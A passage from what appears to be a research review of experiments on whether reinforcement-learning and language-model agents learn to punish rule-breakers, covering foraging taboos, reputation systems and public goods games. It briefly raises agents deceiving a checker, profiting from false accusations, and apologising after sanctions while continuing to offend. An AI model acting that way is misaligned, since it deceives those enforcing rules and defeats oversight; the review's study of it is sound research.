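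The exact scores are less certain than the general pattern. With fine-tuned agents on the social network, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the main results, which used eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a side experiment that used four. Small gaps between mechanisms may therefore be noise.

Escalation could also cause trouble over longer periods, because old mistakes never stop counting. An honest agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports would fall below its starting reliability at its 120th report, and would eventually lose nearly all its influence. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would probably need to let old mistakes expire. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a clever agent might learn to deceive the checker, which their experiments did not cover.

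The experiments are strong evidence that careless enforcement can be worse than none. They are weaker evidence that enforcement has to be designed, since every version had written norms and a reporting system from the start. Agents also lost nothing by reporting under most of the mechanisms, so the results can't show whether they would accept a loss to enforce a norm. Testing whether enforcement has to be designed would require a comparison with agents that can punish one another but have no declared rules. If those agents regularly came to enforce useful norms, enforcement would need much less design.

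### Who writes the rules

Critics can object that designed enforcement will uphold bad rules if the designer chooses them. The agent in Skymeadow learned which chieftain the village obeyed, but not whether the chieftain's advice was good. A company that runs a marketplace could declare price-cutting a breach, and agents trained to respect declared rules would help keep prices high. Letting agents vote on their rules, as some shared-resource games do, would not necessarily protect people outside the group either.

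Hadfield and Weingast recognise a version of this problem. In their model, a rule has to suit only the people whose participation makes punishment effective. If two members of an elite can organise a boycott without a peasant's help, the rule need not cover wrongs done to the peasant.

Supporters can reply that unplanned rules aren't guaranteed to be good either. In Boyd and Richerson's model, groups can enforce wasteful rules as firmly as useful ones, and participants in some cities punished the most generous contributors. At least a written rule has an author whom others can hold responsible, and an operator can correct it without waiting for a group to fail. In the market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the full schedule of sanctions and kept a permanent log of every penalty, which would let an outsider check how the monitor used its powers.

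That reply works only if someone can both inspect the rules and change them. Automatic enforcement also removes a safeguard in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where a rule fails if the people who must enforce it stop finding it worthwhile. An operator whose software imposes the fines doesn't need the agents' support. The operator can also apply the same bad rule to every group on the platform, which would leave no group with a better rule for the others to copy.

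## Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn to punish rule-breakers

Agents that learn only from reward start out acting at random and haven't learned norms from human text. If they come to punish rule-breakers, the cause must be their rewards or their design. The individual-advantage view predicts that they will learn to punish where they gain more reward than they lose by it, and will stop punishing elsewhere. Much therefore depends on who bears the loss from punishing in each experiment, and on whether the designer made punishing rewarding on balance.

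### Foraging with a poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of 12 agents to forage for berries, eight at a time, in a small two-dimensional world. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the coloured squares around it. A berry was worth 4 points, and berries grew back so quickly that the agents hardly competed for them. Berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, further berries were worth only 1 point to it, with no visible sign of the cause.

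Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired. In the version with no rule, the beam had no other effect. In the version with an important rule, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, a mark visible to the other agents but not to itself. Any agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappeared. Another version added a taboo on one harmless berry, with the same mark and reward. Köster and colleagues call this added taboo a "silly rule".

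| Action | Acting agent | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry while healthy | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Punishing an offender earned almost as much as eating four berries. An agent that couldn't tell who was marked would gain on average from firing only if more than 57% of its targets were marked. At that rate, the expected gain (15 × 0.57) about equals the expected loss (20 × 0.43).

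The researchers trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and 5 without rules. With no rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time the harm set in, an agent had eaten many other berries, so the learning algorithm couldn't link the harm to the berry that caused it. The taboo helped by adding a 35-point loss much sooner after the mistake. In both versions with rules, agents soon spent less time poisoned. Once the initial learning was over, these groups also earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting losses from punishment.

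### Why a pointless rule sped up learning

For part of the training, groups with the pointless rule earned more than groups with only the important rule, even though they had an extra taboo to enforce and one fewer kind of berry to eat without risking punishment. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, the groups with the pointless rule did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after a statistical correction for making ten comparisons.

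A second taboo helps agents learn to punish because it gives them more practice. Early in training, agents fire at random and mostly hit others that have done nothing wrong, so they first learn to fire less. They need to encounter enough marked agents to discover that hitting one is rewarded. If agents eat all 24 colours equally often, one taboo produces a mark for every 24 berries eaten, and two taboos produce a mark for every 12. The mark looks the same whichever taboo was broken, so whatever an agent learns about spotting, chasing and hitting offenders works for both rules. Learning to avoid pink berries, by contrast, doesn't help an agent avoid berries of another colour.

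Enforcement came before compliance because agents had little reason to comply until others punished reliably. An agent that eats the harmless taboo berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35, so breaking the rule still gains points on average if the others punish fewer than about 11% of breaches. In the experiment, punishment of marked agents first rose steeply, then fell as the agents ate fewer taboo berries. Late in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, although their world contained twice as many.

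Populations that punished more during the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned during the second fifth. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.39). Köster and colleagues also tested agents outside their groups, in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The practice explanation is therefore well supported, although the gain in total reward was temporary. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that maintaining a useless norm has its own drawbacks, which would count strongly against such rules in the real world.

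### The reward for punishing

The experiment provides much less evidence about why agents would punish in the first place. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment will evolve, since they gave the agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing.

Researchers disagree about how artificial that reward is. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call it clearly unrealistic to assume that punishment directly rewards the punisher, though they were criticizing other methods. But Köster and colleagues point to a human precedent in medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful and juries could declare the offender an outlaw. Iceland had no police force, but anyone could then take the outlaw's property.

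The more unusual feature of the foraging world is that it marked every offender and nobody else. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points, so the agents learned to enforce accurately because only accurate enforcement was rewarded. Rewarding punishers also worked in Alam and Rai's experiments when a rule limited whom they could fine. On Ye and Steinhardt's platforms, by contrast, agents could gain from false accusations.

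Köster and colleagues also suggest that a slight tendency to copy the majority, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, could supply such a reward without a designer if people punish those who don't join in. They expect that if the environment marked agents that left an offender unpunished, the others would learn to punish them too. That would reproduce Axelrod's metanorm, but the reward for punishing would still come from the environment.

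### Learning what the group disapproves of

In the foraging world, a fixed list in the environment defined what counted as a breach. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed that list in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* and had agents learn the norm from one another's behaviour.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' method, when one agent comes within range of another, it can either hit it with a punishing beam, which counts as disapproval, or leave it alone, which counts as approval. All agents can see a public record of these decisions, including what the deciding agent could see at the time. The researchers compare the record to a database of every occasion on which one driver could have honked at another, whether or not the driver did. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a small program that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what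 the agent now sees. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of.

Early in training, agents may by chance hit idle neighbours slightly more often than busy ones. The classifiers learn this difference, and the built-in motive then leads agents to punish idleness more often. This makes the pattern in the record clearer, which further strengthens the classifiers' predictions. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two simulated problems that required collective effort, it reduced free-riding and raised agents' average earnings. It also led agents to cooperate in the same way, which matters when there are several ways to cooperate and a mixture of them achieves little.

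Nothing in this process favours useful norms over useless ones. An early accident determines what the agents come to punish, so the group may settle on a norm that serves it worse than another would have. Vinitsky and colleagues regard this as a realistic feature. It also means that separate groups of identical agents could end up with different norms, and cultural group selection requires such differences between groups.

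The agents in this study learn which acts to punish, but they start with a desire to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues assume this desire because they think people have it too. Without it, an agent could learn from the public record only what the others punish, which would give it a reason to avoid those acts but not to punish them. Vinitsky and colleagues also note that agents that learn without sharing any information usually fail at cooperation problems like this one, unless the environment makes cooperation easy.

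Newer evidence suggests that public sanctions are harder to learn from than this result implies. In the cafés and shops that Li and colleagues simulated, reinforcement-learning agents completed their tasks without a violation in only about 8% to 13% of tests, even though they received penalties and could see who else had broken the rule. The agents around them followed fixed scripts, so punishment could not spread among them, and the learning agents had to work out an existing rule instead of helping to create one.

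### Reputation and the choice of partners

A designer can also make cooperation or punishment worthwhile through reputation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses a game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples worth 1 point each. The apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Players can also give up 4 points to fine another player 40. Each point given up therefore removes 10 from the target, compared with 3 in the games played with people.

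The agents had a built-in concern for how their contribution compared with the group's. If *c* is the amount of pollution an agent has cleaned and *m* is the group average, the agent's reward changed by

−*α* × max(*m* − *c*, 0) − *β* × max(*c* − *m*, 0).

McKee and colleagues set *α* between 2.4 and 3.0 and *β* between 0.16 and 0.20. With values in the middle of these ranges, an agent that has cleaned two units less than average loses 5.4 points, while one that has cleaned two units more loses about 0.4. The penalty for cleaning less than average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more by the same amount.

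The researchers trained 120 agents and recruited 120 people to play the same game. In some rounds players could identify one another and see who had contributed, while in others they were anonymous. Both agents and people cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. Nobody had programmed the agents to take turns, so it is impressive that the model predicted this behaviour in people.

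The human half of the study is better evidence on punishment, because people brought their own concern for reputation to the game, whereas the agents' concern came from the formula. In effect, the formula makes a lazy agent fine itself, so no other agent has to spend 4 points punishing it. This solves the second-order free-rider problem much as the automatic monitor did in the market experiment, except that the monitoring is now built into each agent. A company could build such a motive into its own agents, but it couldn't count on agents trained by other companies to have one.

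*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared populations with different combinations of second-party punishment (also called direct punishment), third-party punishment, partner choice and reputation. Second-party punishment promoted cooperation, and was more effective when agents could also choose their partners and see their reputations. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation in the long run, and the two kinds together produced the most cooperation in the fewest rounds of training. However, populations that used second-party punishment earned significantly more reward.

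More cooperation can leave a population poorer because punishment takes points from both the punisher and the punished. In the public goods game described earlier, a contribution of 20 points adds 12 to the group's total, while a punisher who spends 4 points to remove 12 from someone else reduces the total by 16. If each contribution required a punishment of that size, the group would lose 4 points per contribution, even with everyone contributing. A designer who measures only how often agents cooperate could therefore choose a kind of enforcement that leaves the group worse off.

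Dasgupta and Musolesi expect punishers to recover their losses through reputation, much as in Jordan and colleagues' signalling model. Whether they do depends on how the designer calculates reputation. Under a rule called image scoring, an agent's reputation falls whenever it refuses to cooperate, even with a known cheat, so agents have no incentive to refuse cheats. A reputation system may also reward harmful punishment as well as useful punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi warn that competition for partners can encourage agents to punish cooperators to make a rival less attractive.

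### When punishing brings no bonus

In recent work, Tang and colleagues gave several kinds of learning agent a punishing action, with no extra reward for using it, and trained them on games that reward selfishness. In one of these, the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. A full-strength punishment takes 1.1 points from both the target and the punisher.

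Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents did not learn to punish effectively in this setting, and both agents went on taking each other's coins, even though it seems that punishing should benefit the individual. The fine slightly exceeds the gain from taking the wrong coin, and an agent that gives up 1.1 points to prevent even one such theft avoids losing 2. A variant with a separate network for deciding whom to punish also failed, although Tang and colleagues rewarded that network for the total earnings of both agents.

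These failures weaken the individual-advantage view as a prediction about AI agents. Agents may not learn to punish even if punishing would benefit them in the long run, because the loss is immediate and the benefit comes only after the other agent changes its behaviour. The other agent learns only if it is punished consistently, and neither agent has a reason to begin. Axelrod's simulations avoided this problem by starting with many players who were already vengeful.

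Bonuses for punishing also caused problems. One method in the comparison rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group's consensus, much as Vinitsky and colleagues did. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing everything the other did and collected no coins. Another method with a bonus did worse than ordinary agents in three of the four games. The foraging agents didn't punish indiscriminately because they lost 20 points whenever they hit an innocent target. A bonus for punishing apparently works only if it depends on punishing the right agent.

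In Tang and colleagues' own method, which involves no bonus, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would harm it most. If the other agent does something the network rates as more harmful than average, the first agent punishes it, more severely for worse acts. The first agent punishes less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced the number of offences. In the Coin Game, agents using this method earned 24.6 points in total, compared with 0.01 when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one.

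However, a formula decides when these agents punish, and they can't learn to ignore it. The consequences are clear in Tang and colleagues' analysis of a public goods game with five players. Each can contribute 1 point, and the experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, while each of the other four players fines a non-contributor *δ*. Contributing is therefore better if

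4 × *δ* > 0.4,

which means that *δ* must be above 0.1. The punisher's own loss doesn't appear in this condition, because an agent has to punish whether or not it contributes. In the simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when punishing cost 1.4 points. Fines of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

The result shows that learning agents respond well to consistent punishment, but the design makes second-order free-riding (leaving the punishing to others) impossible. The method also treats any act that harms the punisher as an offence, whether or not it breaks a shared rule, so the agents' behaviour is closer to a victim's retaliation than to third-party enforcement of a norm. For example, a seller's agent would classify a competitor's price cut as an offence.

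In an earlier study, *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In every round, each cooperator had a 20% chance of having to punish all the defectors next to it, losing points for each one it punished. Defectors never had to punish, so an agent could escape the duty only by defecting.

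About 47% of agents cooperated when there was no punishment. Punishment raised that figure when punishers gave up little to impose it. When they gave up 0.4 points each time, the outcome depended on the size of the fine. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues show, cooperation died out with a fine of 0.62 points and became widespread with a fine of 0.63. Below this threshold, the population would have been better off without any punishment, because agents had learned not to cooperate so that they wouldn't have to punish.

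Near the threshold, the same settings could also lead to either outcome, depending on whether a few cooperators happened to form a cluster early. Agents learned to cooperate when enough of their neighbours did, so a cluster that survived would spread. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found the same difficulty in starting coordinated punishment.

### Training agents on a shared reward

Most of these studies reward each agent for its own results. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, instead trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine copies, with one reward for the whole team. An agent that gives something up to keep its team working then gets as much credit for the team's success as any other member, which should make second-order free-riding much less appealing.

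Zarov and colleagues then tested the model on a public goods game it hadn't been trained on. Without a punishment stage, players contributed an average of 81% of their holdings at step 100 of training. This fell to 31% by step 150 and recovered only to about 50% by step 200. With a punishment stage, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The possibility of punishment therefore kept the agents contributing, while training for a common goal didn't make them reliably generous without it.

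The origin of this response to punishment is less clear. Contributions under punishment were already near their maximum at step 50 and showed no trend afterwards, so the team reward probably didn't create it. Unlike the foraging agents, the model had also learned from human text, and could have learned from it that free-riders get punished. High contributions also don't show that the agents would keep punishing at a loss, because they rarely need to punish when the threat alone keeps contributions high.

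When agents in these experiments learned to punish, a designer had usually supplied a reward, a motive or a reputation system that made punishing worthwhile. Second-party punishment in Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations may be an exception, since it promoted cooperation even before they added partner choice and reputation. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo of DeepMind worked on the foraging, public-sanctions and Clean Up studies. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) still cites the foraging and public-sanctions studies as its examples of research on norms with this kind of agent.

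None of the experiments on foraging, public sanctions, reputation or unrewarded punishment made groups compete. They test whether agents can learn to punish when they have a reason to, whereas cultural group selection is a theory about where that reason comes from. If competition gave people their taste for punishing, then the designer's 35-point bonus replaces a motive that humans developed over thousands of years of rivalry. Köster and colleagues point out that their model doesn't rely on competition between groups and supports no conclusions about it. They suggest adding a second layer of selection, in which the success of whole groups would determine which agents survive.

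## Whether language-model agents pay to punish

Language-model agents might punish rule-breakers without any bonus from a designer, since they have learned from many texts in which people do so. The simplest test is to offer a model the choice once. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked models whether they would give up some of their points to punish a player who had refused to cooperate. The model was the victim in one game and a bystander in another.

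They asked each model 100 times. The second model in each pair below is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 |

The bystander figures match or exceed the roughly 60% of human observers who punished in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments. Unlike the people in those experiments, GPT-4o punished far more often on behalf of others than on its own behalf.

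Willingness to punish also didn't depend on willingness to cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 contributed in none of its 100 public goods games, yet punished in all 100 games as a bystander. Weber, Weisel and Gächter found the same combination in some human free-riders. Reasoning made models less cooperative in every family Li and Shirado tested, but it had no consistent effect on punishment. With reasoning, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished less as victims and more as bystanders than their non-reasoning versions did.

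This is good evidence that some models will choose to punish at a loss when a prompt offers the option. But 100 answers to the same prompt mostly measure how consistently a model responds to one description of a well-known game. The loss also has no later consequences for the model, whereas in a repeated game losses accumulate in the agent's record and other agents can respond.

### Joining a group that can punish

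In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, with the same multiplier of 1.6 as in the public goods game described earlier. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens to punish or reward one another. Each punishment token took 3 tokens from its target, and each reward token gave its target 1.

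If nobody punishes in this game, the average payoff is

40 + 0.6 × *c*,

where *c* is the average contribution. Rewards don't change the average, because they only move tokens from one agent to another. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The last column of the table uses this to work out how much each model's agents lost to punishment per round.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
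|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
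| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

People in an earlier version of this game used 1.66 punishments for every reward, and by the end 93% of them were in the sanctioning group, which allowed punishment. Every language model instead used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o agents nearly always joined the sanctioning group and then hardly ever punished anyone, yet they earned the most.

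Llama agents contributed slightly more than people did (18.7 tokens against 18.3), but fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, Llama agents still contributed 18.8. This result comes from a single run, but it fits Huynh and colleagues' finding that several models contribute about the same amount whatever the stakes.

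Losses from punishment could also exceed the gains from cooperation. Agents running on o3-mini at high effort gained an average of 7.5 tokens per round from contributing and lost 10.6 to punishment, so they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. These figures also come from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models cooperated less. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The lower cooperation may reflect OpenAI's models of that period more than reasoning in general, given the 2026 finding that Anthropic's most advanced models mostly cooperated even in a game's final round.

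The agents also had to explain their decisions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the explanations. Among the most cooperative models, moral considerations appeared in 35% of explanations for punishing or rewarding, but in only 1% of explanations for contributing. Being asked to judge others apparently prompts more moral language than deciding how to use one's own tokens. But the explanations don't establish that moral considerations caused the decisions.

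### Too much punishment, or almost none

Models differ even more when strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

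After each generation, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Selection therefore acted on individual agents in one population, not on competing teams.

Average payoffs rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude populations succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs some minimum level of generosity at the start, which is plausible but hard to establish from five runs.

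In a second version, donors could also punish, spending *x* units to take 2*x* from the recipient. A donor who punished a recipient for being stingy with someone else would be a third-party punisher and would not meet that recipient again. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without the option to punish. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect on their payoffs.

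Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, yet their average payoff rose and more of their runs succeeded. Five runs of ten generations, each playing the game twice, contain 7,200 encounters, so 0.06% is about four punishments. That is too few to have disciplined five populations directly, but the threat of punishment might have, since the prompt included the warning "others may punish you too". The improvement might also be chance, because payoffs varied so much between runs of the same model.

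Claude agents had another way to enforce generosity, which was to give less to ungenerous recipients. This lets the donor keep more units, so it avoids the sacrifice that makes punishment a puzzle. One strategy from the tenth generation, for example, was to start with a 62% donation and give less to recipients who had recently given little. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents. Knowing how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved apparently helped donors judge whom to trust.

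Claude's populations may have become more generous and cooperative simply because Claude tends to rewrite any strategy in a kinder form, rather than because of selection. In the runs that Vallinder and Hughes examined, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem in its own experiment by adding a comparison without selection.

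### Who gets punished

Punishment supports a norm only if it falls on those who break it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5 over ten rounds of the four-player public goods game described earlier.

Adding punishment raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. With Qwen agents, punishment lowered final contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of those sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. Agents running the largest model instead punished low contributors.

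Revenge probably explains why some people punish generous contributors, but Teo found no sign of it among the agents. Agents that received more punishment in one round didn't punish more in the next, and two of the models punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo's software recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the results show.

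*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result. In one of its runs without punishment, contributions fell from 46% of the agents' resources to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although agents punished only at the beginning. Punishment raised final contributions in every run.

Without punishment, contributions collapsed in *Bias Cascade*, but Teo's agents were still contributing between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round, so they had no collapse for punishment to prevent. This difference makes the two results easier to reconcile. However, the model in *Bias Cascade* also correctly predicted that punishment would raise contributions, so it may have been reproducing a result from its training data.

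Agents can also punish people for enforcing a norm. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's norms game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The agents then saw everyone's scores and who had cheated, and discussed them. During the discussion, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

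The prompt gave every agent levels of boldness and vengefulness from 1 to 7. Agents punished often only when both levels were high, and even then the ten runs differed widely. In one run every agent punished all the others, while in two runs no agent punished.

In two runs almost every agent cheated, and agents who punished cheating were then punished by the others, who treated punishing a cheat as a disruption of the established order. In two more runs, an honest agent punished a cheat, and a second cheat retaliated on the first cheat's behalf. Horiguchi and colleagues interpret the punishment of punishers as a metanorm that arose from discussion alone. If so, it is the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm, because it protects rule-breakers from punishment.

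The experiment is weaker evidence that agents choose to punish at all, because an agent told that its vengefulness is 6 out of 7 has more or less been told to punish. The researchers did not tell the agents whom to punish, and the agents' choices of target are the more interesting result.

### Strategies that the prompt assigns

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, went further by assigning each agent a whole strategy. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B played a game in which groups of four split a restaurant bill equally, so each agent had an incentive to order the expensive meal. Some agents were moralists, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, some punished only offenders, and some cooperated without punishing anyone. The rest, called reluctant cooperators, ordered the expensive meal until another agent punished them.

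The agents followed their assigned strategies without error. This shows that the model can carry out even the complicated moralist strategy, but it can't show whether an agent would punish without instructions. The experiment was mainly about which strategies would spread when agents copied one another. An agent with payoff *A* that compared itself with an agent with payoff *B* copied the other's strategy with probability

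1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*B* − *A*)</sup>).

If the other agent is 3 points ahead, the probability is about 95%.

The researchers tested two starting mixtures of strategies under three conditions, running one ten-round simulation of each combination. When the target lost 3 or 6 points for every point the punisher spent, punishers and moralists displaced the reluctant cooperators. When the prompt gave no figures and left the size of the penalty to the model, the reluctant cooperators took over in both mixtures, apparently because the model chose penalties too small to deter anyone.

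Six simulations are too few to learn much about which kind of punisher does best. Under the formula, an agent copies another with an equal payoff half the time, so in a population of eight a strategy can easily take over by luck. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary and attribute some of the swings between punishers and moralists to this randomness.

Horiguchi and colleagues also selected traits by payoff. In each of 40 rounds of selection, the two highest-scoring agents left two copies each and the two lowest-scoring left none. Average boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around the middle of the scale, and punishment increased and then settled down. When the researchers replaced the numbers with short descriptions of personality, one population kept cheating while two others quickly eliminated cheats. Populations running on the same model can therefore end up with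 different norms, depending on the personalities they start with.

### A shared lake with hidden payoffs

Agents in these games usually know exactly what a punishment costs and does. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents less information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. The agents played villagers who fished from a shared lake without knowing how their effort would affect the stock. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, could punish one other villager, read about other villagers' efforts and earnings, and voted on a written rule for the community.

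An agent's wealth *P* changes from one round to the next according to

*P*(*t* + 1) = *P*(*t*) + *h* − *c* − *γB* − *βV*.

Here *h* is the agent's catch, which increases with its effort and the stock of fish, and *c* is what it eats. *B* is 1 if the agent punished someone and *V* is 1 if someone punished it; otherwise each is 0. Punishing therefore takes *γ* from the punisher and *β* from the target. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves, and a run ends when the first agent starves or the fish run out.

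Gupta and colleagues varied whether the fish in the lake grew back slowly or quickly, and whether the agents' first instructions were altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do"). They also tried mixed populations. They ran each condition ten times, for at most 50 rounds per run.

In the poor lake, populations running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they began with altruistic instructions. Smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their instructions. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 populations often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o populations typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic populations of smaller models starved because they caught too little. Choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival in the rich lake, compared with 2% for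 the starting instructions.

Voting on a rule helped more than learning from successful neighbours. In tests with three of the models, populations lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only social learning and 27.1 with only the vote. With only the vote, GPT-4o's populations lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models averaged 32.3. In one DeepSeek-R1 population, the agents eventually proposed a rule that set a range of fishing effort "with penalties", so they at least wrote enforcement into their norms.

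It is much less clear whether the agents gave anything up to enforce those norms. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the language-model agents punished, and they list the punisher's loss, *γ*, as zero in their settings. They showed that removing punishment hastens collapse among simple programs with fixed rules, but they didn't show this for language models.

Punishment might even have caused some of the collapses. With the listed settings, the lake can sustainably supply each of ten villagers with about 4.5 fish per round if fish grow back quickly and 1.5 if they grow back slowly. A single punishment takes away 10, which is more than six rounds' sustainable catch when fish grow back slowly. That is enough to starve an agent with few reserves, which ends the run.

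### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in wording can affect contributions as much as the option to punish does. In prompts to Qwen agents, Teo called the same sanction a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 10.7 tokens when the sanction was called a punishment and 5.9 when it was called points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they were 12.6 for a punishment and 16.0 for a fee.

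No label was consistently better, so Teo concludes that the expense of punishing, rather than the word used for it, lowers contributions. But the gaps between labels are often larger than the effect of adding punishment, which was at most 2.32 tokens. With the label "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without sanctions. The safer conclusion is that punishment didn't produce the large increase seen in people, and that its exact effect on these models is uncertain.

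Some models are less sensitive to wording than others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a community project, with an "accountable" group in place of the sanctioning one. Llama agents behaved almost exactly as before, but the share of cases in which o1-mini agents contributed next to nothing fell from 69% to 46%.

Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent could respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. Experiments that let agents talk, as Horiguchi and colleagues' did, therefore need to measure what agents do after a punishment rather than what they say about it.

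The models' age is another reason for caution. Most date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Even Teo's 2026 experiment used an older family. Gemini 1.5 Flash's wasteful punishment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's restraint show how much two models of the same period could differ under identical rules, but these results are a poor guide to how either company's current models would behave.

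## Whether competition between groups has the same effect on AI agents

Language models from the same period can differ greatly in how readily they punish, so competition between teams running on different models could select for or against punishment. Whether it would favour the teams that punish depends on conditions that human groups meet only partly and that AI groups may meet completely or not at all.

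### What competition between groups requires

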